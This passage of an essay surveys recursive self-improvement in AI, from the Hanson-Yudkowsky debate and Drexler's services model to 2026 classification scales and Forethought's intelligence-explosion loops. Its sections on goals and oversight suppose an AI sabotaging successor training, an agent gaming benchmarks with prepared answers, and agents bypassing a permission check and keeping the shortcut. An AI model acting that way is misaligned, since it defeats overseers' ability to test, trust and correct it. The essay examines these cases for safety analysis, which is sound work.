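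He measured ability by something like economic output, so an AI able to take over a world of some ten billion people had to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person. That takes 33 doublings, and more if the AI starts out below the human level. Twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness multiply its ability about a million times, which he called nowhere near enough. In AI research he had seen only endless variations on a few recycled architectures.

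Yudkowsky rejected this way of adding up ability. He argued that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, even though a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the volume of a human's, and that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. If he is right, 33 doublings is the wrong target. He roughly estimated that an AI would improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold between the critical point in its development and its acquiring nanotechnology, and would improve further after that. He also noted that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and that human reasoning has many visible flaws, so a better-designed mind should be able to go well beyond the human level. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. The flaws in human thinking are good evidence that better minds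 are possible, but weak evidence of how quickly a single project could find the improvements.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could trade what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs that had separately learned what an apple is would each store the idea in a form the other could not read, and that developers would find it easier to have each new system learn everything again. Hanson replied that academic researchers neglect compatibility because they care more about writing papers than making real systems, and that commercial developers try much harder to match standards.

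Events since then have not clearly favoured either Hanson or Yudkowsky. The spread of the transformer to nearly all large models is the sort of convergence Hanson predicted. As Yudkowsky expected, developers generally cannot move weights from one model into another with a different structure. But language models can all read text, so a developer can train one model on another's answers even if the two share no internal structure. Hanson had also stressed the importance of content, calling it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. He spoke well of Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models have come much further with mostly raw text than Cyc did with typed-in facts. But that text contains a vast amount of human content, which Hanson had said an AI would need to inherit.

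Yudkowsky's best reply doesn't depend on locality. He said it was much easier to argue that AIs would not outrun one another than that AIs as a group would not outrun humans, and if the group has no use for people, it hardly matters which project was ahead. Hanson answered that AIs would still need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. This offers some protection, but people have often upheld property rights among themselves while denying them to outsiders.

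### Automated research without a self-improving agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained in detail how AI could drive its own progress without any system that improves itself. Drexler starts from the work of AI researchers, who develop training algorithms, build benchmarks, search for architectures and design chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires an AI that can do everything. Developers can automate them one at a time, and as they do, each hour of human work yields more progress, with no obvious limit.

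Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. One of these services is developing new services. If a customer needs software to translate a language that no existing system covers, development services can define the task, choose and train the components, test the result and upgrade it as users send reports. The resulting translator can be excellent at translation without being able to build anything. On this account, general intelligence belongs to the whole pool of services, and "self"-improvement can't be located in any one part of it.

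He also thinks self-modification is usually poor engineering. When many copies of a system are in use, the developer can pool their experience, train one upgraded version, test it and install it everywhere. A copy that rewrote itself could learn only from its own experience. And a single agent that handled its whole development process would still have to do all the work of a research laboratory.

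Drexler's argument about timing bears on the 2008 debate. An AI would have to be good at AI development before it could rewrite itself into something dangerous, and its developers could use that ability for ordinary research first. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he predicted that developers would "pounce" on each such advance and use it to build a broader range of services. So by the time anyone could build a self-improving agent, the world would already have very capable AI of other kinds. This weakens the case for a lone agent that surprises everybody. It weakens the case for a lone company less, because a company could automate its research as Drexler describes and keep the results to itself.

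In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that recursive improvement has begun. Much of the essay is about removing obstacles to research. Researchers once worked out by hand, for each family of models, how to adjust the weights to reduce the loss. Theano and later libraries automated the mathematics, which let many more people build neural networks. Better methods for choosing training settings often need about a tenth of the computing used by a naive search through every combination. Drexler thinks relaxing one bottleneck speeds research up only a little, but breaking all of them would be revolutionary.

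The examples make it plausible that many small tools add up, but they are weaker evidence of a loop in which AI improves AI. Theano helped people improve AI, but it was ordinary mathematical software rather than AI. The essay also doesn't measure how much faster AI research as a whole has become.

A more serious difficulty is that the tools are less specialised than Drexler pictured in 2019. A single language model can now read the papers, write the training code and draft the tests. Developers use one for all of this because a broadly trained model is often better and cheaper than a set of narrow ones. Drexler grants in the later essay that language models provide general, human-like help with research. He can still answer that we can't infer from a model's breadth whether it has goals of its own, and that a developer can give a very broad model a small task and have it stop when the task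 is done.

He disputes that progress has to require self-rewriting agents, but he never claimed that they were impossible. He concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that advanced services would make such agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build artificial general intelligence of the agent kind unless others actively prevent it.

### Three processes under one name

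In March 2026 a contributor to an online forum on AI risk complained that people use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three processes that differ in mechanism, speed and limits. This division sorts the processes by the layer where the change happens. The last column of the table adds an older way to classify them, by which system gets better.

| Process | What happens | What limits it | What gets better |
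|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding-level | The same model does more because of better tools, control code and division of tasks | Mostly engineering and integration | Usually the running agent |
| R&D-level | AI helps to design architectures, tune settings and run experiments | Computing power, data, ideas, organisational overhead, time for testing | A successor model, or the whole field |
| Model-internal | A model understands its own workings well enough to redesign them | Largely unknown | The model itself |

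This scheme improves on the older division mainly by splitting self-modification into changes to scaffolding and deliberate changes to weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its scaffolding, and its successes are not evidence that a model could deliberately redesign its own weights. That would require major advances in interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations mean. Many people use "RSI" to mean only the redesign of weights, so they may conclude that no self-improvement has started. The forum contributor thought that much of the immediate risk lay in scaffolding, because it can quickly and cheaply turn an existing model into a capable autonomous agent without new algorithmic discoveries.

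Successor training and ecosystem-wide improvement both fall under R&D. This grouping makes sense for a forecaster who wants to know what will slow progress, because chips and testing time are scarce whether one firm does the research or fifty do. But it hides what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about, because a secret project and an open market could have the same bottlenecks and leave very different people in charge.

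The boundary between scaffolding and R&D is also less clear than the table suggests. One reader objected that the limits on R&D apply to scaffolding too. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports this, since its runs were slow and expensive, probably because every new agent had to be tested. Self-play had no obvious place in the table either. One reader proposed it as a separate type, and another considered it a narrow kind of R&D in which the AI learns by experiment. The list also omits a limit raised in another comment, that an agent can keep adding patches and workarounds until its complexity stops it from improving further.

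### Whether goals carry over

An AI that edits itself may change its own goals. Yudkowsky expected this in the default case, where the builders have only a shallow understanding of their system. In his scenario, the AI makes haphazard changes that improve it overall while its values drift. Eventually it becomes capable enough to guarantee that later changes will preserve its values. It then permanently keeps the values it has at that point, which may not be ones the programmers chose.

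A successor model doesn't automatically inherit the older model's goals, because its pre-training starts from random weights. The older model can still pass on its goals and habits, good or bad, if it writes training examples, grades answers or edits the training code. A developer who has made one model trustworthy therefore has to check the next one too.

An AI with aims of its own would face the same problem when building a successor. If it could not be sure that the successor would share its aims, helping to build it might work against them, so the AI would have a reason to do the job badly or interfere with the training. This could slow successor training. The AI would have much less reason to hesitate over rewriting scaffolding, because the model that does the reasoning stays the same. This reluctance would arise only in an AI with aims beyond its current task. A system of the kind Drexler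 describes has no such aims, so it would simply finish the work.

When improvement comes from the whole field, there is no single set of goals to pass on. Drexler's services do bounded jobs with bounded resources, and gathering power would make a service worse at its job. He adds that the human organisations using these services may well pursue power and resources. Much of the concern about an AI's goals therefore shifts to the goals of companies and governments.

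### Who can pull ahead, and whether a pause works

Ecosystem-wide improvement can still produce a runaway leader. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every year, the company's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If AI research then speeds up so much that capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the company's AI 64 times as capable.

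Someone on Hanson's side can reply that the rivals use faster tools too. If they also copy twelve times faster, the lag shrinks to two weeks and the ratio goes back to 1.4. The outcome therefore depends on whether secrets leak faster when research speeds up. Some leaks happen at a human pace, as when engineers change jobs. A company can prevent others by keeping its best model for its own use, but it then gives up the revenue the model would have earned. Leaks hardly reduce an advantage in chips, because a rival that learns a new training method in a day still can't use it at full scale without enough hardware. In 2008, neither side gave hardware much weight compared with insights and content.

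A pause is simplest when all the improvement happens in one program, because switching it off ends the process, but finding the program in time is difficult. Hanson said that if an intelligence explosion took two years and outsiders could see the AI after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky, who thought two years was fast enough for his argument to hold, replied that keeping a project secure for that long is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

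A company that stops training successors halts only its own line of models. If it has no close rival, that may be enough to stop progress at the frontier of AI for a while. Otherwise, the main effect is that a rival takes the lead, which is a strong reason for a company not to pause alone.

In an ecosystem, the effect of one firm stopping depends on how much it contributed to everyone's progress. Suppose five firms each contribute a fifth of the advances that all of them use. If one drops out, the other four need 15 months to do what the five would have done in 12. The delay is longer if the firm also withdraws its existing models than if it only pauses training, because other developers can no longer use those models for AI research or to build their own.

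### What an overseer could inspect

A reviewer can compare versions of an agent's scaffolding and read what the agent changed about itself, but nobody can review changes to weights this way. The main obstacle to reviewing scaffolding is that an agent can produce edits faster than people can read them.

When the improvement goes into a successor, overseers have a finished system to examine. Drexler stresses that learning and performance can be separated in AI, unlike in people, and that each released version can be a fixed piece of software. A company, regulator or outside laboratory can test that version before anyone relies on it. Testers may still miss problems, and a company may use the model in its own research, helping to build the next one, before outsiders have seen it.

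Drexler argues that services give overseers more means of control. Developers can limit the information that a component receives, restrict its size, return it to an earlier state or test it apart from the rest. They can also have independent systems criticise one another's proposals. None of this requires understanding what goes on inside a network. The rise of general models has weakened the last safeguard, independent criticism, the most. If the programmer, the reviewer and the tester are copies of one language model, they are likely to overlook the same mistakes. To get real diversity, developers would have to use different models even when one is the best at every job.

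He also thinks that oversight need not slow research down, because basic research does not act on the outside world. People can therefore monitor it without approving each step and save their close attention for applications. This argument was more plausible when research tools only searched for architectures or tuned settings. Today's research agents run commands on real computers, often with network access, and can do damage there before anyone has turned their results into a product.

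The field as a whole is the hardest to inspect. An overseer could test every important product and still not notice that the tools together had doubled the pace of research, because the speedup would show up only in figures collected from many firms. Those firms have commercial reasons to keep the figures private.

### How the targets mix in one agent

Suppose a developer lets a coding agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine edit its own scaffolding. The agent adds a tool for viewing part of a file and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. Its success rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent, so running it on 1,000 tasks now produces 500 transcripts of solved problems instead of 200. These changes count as self-modification, although the underlying model has stayed the same.

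The developer then trains the next model on the successful transcripts. Zhang and colleagues did not take this step, but it resembles the pooling of experience that Drexler recommends as an alternative to self-modification. Here the pooling passes the results of self-modification on to a successor. The new model may have learned to compare several attempts without a routine that makes it do so. If it has, the agent can drop that routine and start its next round of edits from a stronger base. Meanwhile, an engineer publishes the file-viewing tool and other firms copy it, so the field improves a little too.

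An overseer who put the whole project under a single heading could easily monitor the wrong step. For example, one of the agent's edits might raise its score by recognising the test problems and returning prepared answers. While this trick is in the scaffolding, a reviewer can find and delete it. Once a model has trained on the transcripts, the behaviour may also be in the weights, where no one can find it by reading and deleting the original code won't remove it. Pausing the training would keep the behaviour out of the new model, but the agent would go on editing its scaffolding and producing transcripts for later training.

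## Yampolskiy's levels and later scales of depth

Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes three levels of change a program can make to itself, based on whether the change makes the program more capable and whether it makes the program better at making improvements. At the lowest level, self-modification, a program changes its code without becoming more capable. For example, some computer viruses rewrite themselves with every copy to evade antivirus software, but they do the same thing as before. Most other writers use "self-modification" more broadly, to include changes that make a program more capable.

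At the middle level, weak self-improvement, a program gets better at its task using a fixed method. One of Yampolskiy's examples is the genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's, except that it mutates and combines candidate solutions using simple rules instead of a language model. The solutions improve over many rounds under the same rules for changing and scoring them.

At the top level, strong or recursive self-improvement, the system also improves its ability to improve itself. It can replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so more than once. Yampolskiy knew of no working software of this kind in 2015.

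### Why a fixed method slows down

A fixed method tends to find the easy improvements first, leaving only hard ones. Yampolskiy's example, much the same as Yudkowsky's, is an optimising compiler that works on its own code and gains perhaps 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second and eventually nothing.

The slowdown can be severe. Suppose a search produces candidates at random, all from the same distribution, and keeps the best so far. The $n$-th candidate beats all the earlier ones with probability $1/n$, so the expected number of records, counting the first candidate, is

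$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

The search finds a new best candidate about five times in its first 100 tries and fewer than five more times in the next 9,900. A genetic algorithm does better because it edits its best candidates instead of starting over each time, but it can also run out of small edits that help. A better improver would propose better candidates in the first place.

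Still, a fixed method can produce large gains before it slows down. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to playing Go better than any person, using a learning algorithm that its designers had fixed in advance. Reaching the top level does not guarantee that gains keep growing, although Yampolskiy includes growing gains in his description of that level. If a system becomes 10 per cent better at finding improvements each round while the remaining improvements become 20 per cent harder to find, each gain is about 8 per cent smaller than the last. Lenat's EURISKO stalled even though it could modify the rules that modified its other rules.

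Yampolskiy also excludes improvements that a system buys. More memory of the same type makes a program faster but no better at improving itself, whereas inventing a faster type of memory would count. He adds that hardware generally makes a system faster, and only new algorithms make it better at improving itself. This division is too simple for trained models, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms that way.

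### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described the purest case of the top level, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. The program starts with a proof searcher and an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, that acts in an environment and collects rewards.

The programmers also supply axioms, statements that the machine takes as true. These describe how each instruction changes its memory, what its own starting code is, how the environment may respond, and which events bring rewards or costs. The machine's goal is to maximise its expected total reward from the present moment $t$ to the end of its life $T$:

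$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Computing time counts as a cost, including the time that goes into looking for proofs.

The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so no invalid step can get in. They can also write a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*. The search continues until one of them proves what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

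$$u(\text{run switchprog now}) > u(\text{leave the software as it is})$$

The machine then runs switchprog, which can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or everything at once.

The right-hand side of the condition is demanding because unchanged software keeps searching for better rewrites. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point per step. A rewrite that takes 100 steps to install and raises earnings to 1.2 points per step would yield 1,080 points, compared with 1,000 for never changing. But suppose 50 more steps of searching would turn up a rewrite that takes equally long to install and earns 1.5 points per step. Waiting is then worth 1,325 points, so the target theorem for the smaller rewrite is false and the machine should not be able to prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrites globally optimal, relative to the machine's resources and its initial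 way of searching. The same condition applies at every depth, to a faster proof searcher as well as a better problem solver, so the machine needs no separate procedure for improving its improver.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that nobody had yet implemented the Gödel machine, ten years after Schmidhuber's first version. Kurt Gödel's theorem, which gave the machine its name, is one limit on it. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited time the machine has to pass over some useful rewrites because it can't prove they are useful.

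The practical obstacles are worse. To prove that an edit will help a coding agent, the machine would need axioms about the software projects the agent will work on, and would have to derive the behaviour of a model with billions of weights. Axioms broad enough to be safely true would imply almost nothing about whether the edit helps. More specific axioms might be false, which would make any proof based on them worthless.

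Schmidhuber was not troubled by this because people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. But engineers routinely test and adopt changes that they cannot prove useful, and so have builders of self-improving systems. The system in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* already judged changes by their observed effects on performance, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that current systems rely on statistical estimates and benchmark scores. These systems can make changes without proof, but they lose the guarantee that a change is useful, since a harmful change can pass every test.

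### Two scales from September 2026

*The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement* is a preprint by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. It proposes a five-level scale, which CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes as stages of autonomy. At first an AI only carries out improvement procedures that engineers have designed. Then it starts choosing how to upgrade itself. In later stages it decides what new information or experience it needs, and it adapts to changes after its release. At the highest level it keeps refining the methods used to improve AI. An improvement counts only if it outlasts a single task and passes to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one answer does not qualify.

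This scale measures two things. The lower steps describe people handing decisions to the AI, while the last step describes what the AI changes. If an agent can rewrite its own improvement procedure, as Hyperagents can, but researchers still choose its tasks and benchmarks, it resembles the top level in what it changes and a much lower level in what it decides. The handover of decisions may also have no clear end. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans, because responsibility would pass gradually.

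Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, keep these properties apart. They describe a system by how long its changes last, what it can modify, and how much of the cycle it runs without outside intervention, and they stress that these need not rise together. From this they distinguish local improvement, persistent adaptation and recursive development. In simplified form, one round of improvement is

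$$S_{t+1} = S_t + \mathrm{Select}_{J}\big(U(S_t, X_t)\big)$$

where $S$ is the system's lasting state, including its memory, tools and weights. The updater $U$ proposes changes on the basis of experience $X$, and the evaluator $J$ selects which to keep. In local improvement, a system does better within one episode but $S$ stays the same. In persistent adaptation $S$ changes. In recursive development, the system also modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later changes, which include $U$ and $J$.

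Gong and colleagues designed the division for safety, and their main example shows why persistence matters for that purpose. Two coding agents find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses it without keeping a record, while the other saves it as a reusable skill and earns high scores with it. A later model that trains on the second agent's work may learn the same shortcut. For safety, it makes sense to count any change to the updater or evaluator, even one that makes the system worse at improving, because a system that weakens its own tests has become more dangerous whether or not it has become more capable.

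### Editing the improver and improving it

The scales differ on whether a system only has to edit its improver, the procedure that proposes changes, or also has to make it better. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) credits Duan and colleagues, apparently the team behind the Chinese preprint, with naming these two conditions. Structural recursion means that an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement. Effective recursion also requires the revision to produce better successors on a comparable budget, as judged by an independent assessment.

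Some scales for robots make the second condition explicit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) assigns one level to inherited changes to the improvement process and the next to a controlled demonstration that the revised improver produces larger gains. The highest level in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) is stricter and requires independent evidence that each update yields a larger gain than the previous one.

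| Scheme | What a system must do to reach the top | Must its improver get better? |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Get better at getting better | Yes, with growing gains |
| *The Last AI Built by Humans* | Persistently refine the methods for improving AI | Yes, if "refine" means more than "edit" |
| Gong and colleagues | Modify the procedures behind later changes | No |
| *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* | Show a larger gain from the revised improver | Yes |
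| *Who Improves the Robot?* | Show that each update gains more than the last | Yes, with growing gains |

An improver can get better even as the gains it produces shrink. For example, an improver might raise an agent's score from 20 to 30 per cent, and several rounds later its revised version might raise it only from 40 to 44. But the remaining problems may have been harder, and starting from the original agent, the revised version might have reached 34 per cent instead of 30. A forecaster who looked only at the agent's scores would miss this improvement, and could also mistake an easy stretch of problems for a better improver.

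### An agent whose model stays frozen

These scales classify the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its scaffolding around a frozen model, differently. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang put it at Yampolskiy's middle level, along with nearly all current agents, and hold that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top level. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the defining criterion is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this criterion because the agent that solves the coding tasks also writes the next edit. In the notation above, its updater is part of its state, so a lasting change to its scaffolding also changes the updater.

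*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) is the nearest guide to applying the Chinese scale. It describes a loop that improves a robot's skills while the model stays frozen, and it places that loop on the first three levels without claiming the fifth. There is a stronger case for placing the Darwin Gödel Machine on the fifth level because it edits the code that does the improving, but researchers chose its benchmarks and the rule for selecting parent agents.

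An improver consists of a model and its scaffolding, so it can improve while the model stays frozen, but only if the model is good enough to begin with. The clearest small example is STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024. STOP starts with a short program that asks a language model for better versions of whatever code it receives. It then runs this program on its own code and scores each new version by how good programs are after that version has worked on them. *Dalek* (2026) reports that average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

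In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) propose a swap test for larger systems. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting agent and the same budget, then test the resulting successors on tasks not used in the search. The control run in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, in which the original agent made all the modifications, is weaker evidence because the two runs soon had different agents to work on. One lucky edit early in the full run could have helped every later round without making the improver any better.

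Such tests are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claim a better improvement procedure, 23 make some related comparison, but only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on a matched budget. Only 22 per cent of the 90 audit two or more reruns of the whole loop, so in most of the others the result could come from one lucky run. They also describe a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

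*Dalek* also cites evidence that automatic changes to scaffolding don't consistently beat giving the original agent more computing power per task, once feedback and budgets are equal. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, discovered that it could make several attempts and choose among them, which is partly a way to use more computing power. Its improver has probably improved somewhat, given how early the control run levelled off. But scaffolding can only help a frozen model use the abilities it already has, so this kind of improvement has a ceiling until someone trains or installs a better model.

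*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also requires that the improved improver be able to improve itself. A system could pass the swap test once but fail this requirement, for example if its new tools help it edit other agents but don't help it find further changes to the tools.

### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating ever better AIs by themselves is "nonsense". He pointed out that self-improving systems have existed for decades in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. He thinks real recursion would require an AI to also improve its own training and hardware, and to test the results exhaustively in the real world.

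Bentley is right that much of this is old. Genetic algorithms are a textbook case of Yampolskiy's middle level, and some evolutionary methods from the 1970s adjusted the size of their own mutations. The newer systems differ because they evolve coding agents. A better coding agent may well be better at rewriting coding agents, whereas a better antenna found by a genetic algorithm doesn't help design antennas. The agent can also draw on everything its model has learned about programming.

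His list of requirements is convincing if a single system has to do everything. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through a research effort made up of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, as long as the improvements from each cycle increase the capacity for more. Yampolskiy had already called improvement that involves people indirect recursive improvement. The process can therefore still be recursive when people buy the chips and approve the training runs, although their share of the work should be stated.

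Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up such an effort. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports on an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as would previously have taken two, and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check it fully. Even if the estimate is right and AI does help research, it does not follow that each better model adds more help than the one before.

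Bentley's requirements are more persuasive as limits on how far a loop can go. Software can improve for a while on existing chips, then slow down for lack of new ones. Real-world testing is a serious constraint in robotics because a robot has to carry out each attempt physically, while a coding agent can run thousands of tests overnight. The Chinese researchers also expect a clearer path in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery, according to CNA. Live Science reports that they accept the effort becomes largely pointless if developing and testing the next model costs more than the improvement is worth.

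## Forethought's three loops: software, chip technology and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the Forethought researchers Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), describes three parts of AI development that would each form a feedback loop if AI did all the work. In the software loop, AI develops better software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips. Two of the three loops therefore concern chips, which have no natural place on a scale of depth because a system that runs on twice as many chips has not changed itself.

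### The work in each loop

Software here means everything that improves AI without more or better hardware, including training algorithms, synthetic data, scaffolding and ways of using extra computing power when a model runs. In the central case, AI does all the research and engineering at an AI company, and the only physical step left is running the chips the company already has. The main delay in the loop is training a new leading model, which took about three months when Davidson and colleagues wrote, though changes to scaffolding can be made in days.

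Chip technology covers the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. If AI takes over this work, the same number of factories can produce better chips. This still requires running physical experiments, refitting the factories and printing the chips. Production of a new design can start within weeks, but a few better chips hardly matter to a developer with a huge stock of old ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate from the growth of Nvidia's AI revenue that printing as many chips as already exist takes about a year.

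The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots would mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the factories. More chips would allow better AI, which would design better robots. Building a chip factory takes years, so this loop has the longest cycle.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software first, chip technology next and chip production last. AI companies can generate the data they need to automate their own software work, and the software loop's short cycle gives them a strong incentive to do so. They expect chip technology to take longer because chip engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship at companies that don't develop frontier models, and because their experiments are physical. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. The order concerns all the work in a loop, not the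 first task that AI takes over, so it is consistent with machine-learned chip layout coming years before language models wrote most of any company's code.

The two chip loops are closer in speed than these cycle times suggest. In a forum discussion of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a commenter pointed out that improvements to ASML's machines often require new factories and so take longer than months, and a co-author agreed. Part of the chip technology loop is therefore limited by how long it takes to build factories.

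*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) explains how physical production could also speed up before good robots exist. AI could watch manual workers through phone cameras and advise them, and it could reorganise whole factories. People who had lost office jobs could switch to manual work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that all this would raise physical output about tenfold. This gain would be one-off, because people can work only so efficiently. The loop itself begins when robots can build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it would double in around a year with plentiful AI labour and today's physical technology. Similarly, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, takes data on US industry to imply that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every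 year.

### How the loops combine

Davidson and colleagues think the earlier loops would still be running when a later one starts. This gives three kinds of intelligence explosion, a term they use loosely for very fast AI progress that AI itself drives. An order of magnitude in the table is a factor of ten in effective compute.

| Explosion | Loops it needs | Chance that progress accelerates | Room before physical limits |
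|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | About 75% | About 18 |
| Full-stack | All three | About 90% | About 23, or 32 with all the sun's energy |

If the software explosion fails, the other two can still happen. Progress accelerates when the returns parameter is above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles output. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) add up the parameters of the loops involved. If the parameter for software is 0.7, automation would give software progress an initial boost, but it would then slow down again. Once AI had also automated chip research, progress would accelerate if that loop contributed more than 0.3. Better chips would also make new software research possible after the software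 loop had stalled, since they allow larger experiments and need software of their own.

The chances in the table are Forethought's judgements, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war. Chip technology has a 65 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, and chip production 80 per cent. If software and chip technology were independent, the chance that at least one would be strong enough alone would already be 82.5 per cent, more than the 75 per cent in the table. The lower figure makes sense if the loops tend to fail together. That could happen if extra intelligence doesn't help much with research, perhaps because experiments are the constraint, since this would weaken every loop. The chip loops are therefore a less reliable backup for the software loop than their individual chances suggest.

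An explosion that needs chips would start more gradually than one in software, but it might speed up later. In one scenario, software alone adds six or more orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in designing chips and building factories, so the physical loops start fast. In two other scenarios, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion. Davidson and colleagues say that strategists have given these two scenarios relatively little thought.

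Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson (2025) define accelerating progress as each jump in capability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, taking less time than the one before. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version, OscarD questioned this definition because it doesn't specify how many jumps have to speed up, and because progress can slow down while remaining very fast. For example, ten jumps that take 1 month, 1.1 months and so on up to 1.9 months are decelerating but take only 14.5 months in total, while three jumps that take 24, 23 and 22 months are accelerating but take almost six years. OscarD preferred to ask when the handover to AI begins, how long it lasts, and when and at what level progress plateaus. These questions are more useful to anyone who has to prepare for an intelligence explosion than whether progress is accelerating.

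### Where the physical limits come from

The estimates of room for improvement come from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought warns is a rough research note. For software, Forethought compared AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations over a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed a future model trained with $10^{29}$ operations, which it called GPT-6 before OpenAI released a model of that name. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would have needed 100,000 times as much computing to learn, which leaves at least five orders of magnitude for better software.

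The brain is not the limit either, because people spend little of their time on focused study, the quality of what they learn from could be much higher, and evolution is a blind search that had to work with biological materials. Forethought adds four to ten orders of magnitude to account for these factors, for a total of nine to fifteen, and takes the midpoint of twelve. In the three-loops paper, posted the same day, Davidson and colleagues put the figure at about thirteen.

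For chip technology, the limit is on energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit. At room temperature this allows

$$\frac{1}{k_B T \ln 2} \approx 3\times 10^{20}\ \text{erasures per joule}$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. Forethought allows about ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers, so a chip at the limit would perform $3\times10^{19}$ operations per joule. Today's chips manage about $10^{13}$, which leaves a factor of three million, or about six orders of magnitude. Only about two of the six are available within the current way of making chips, according to an estimate that Forethought takes from the research institute Epoch AI. If nobody finds a successor to today's chip technology, the AI-technology explosion has room for about 14 orders of magnitude instead of 18. Reversible computing,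 which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

Forethought bases its estimate for chip production on how much electricity the chips could use. AI chips use between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's supply. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of 300,000-fold, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

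At the recent rate of roughly tenfold growth a year, twelve orders of magnitude would take twelve years. Davidson and colleagues also count each thousandfold increase in effective compute as a capability jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software alone could produce about four such jumps. This conversion assumes that a relationship observed over a few generations of models will hold far outside the tested range.

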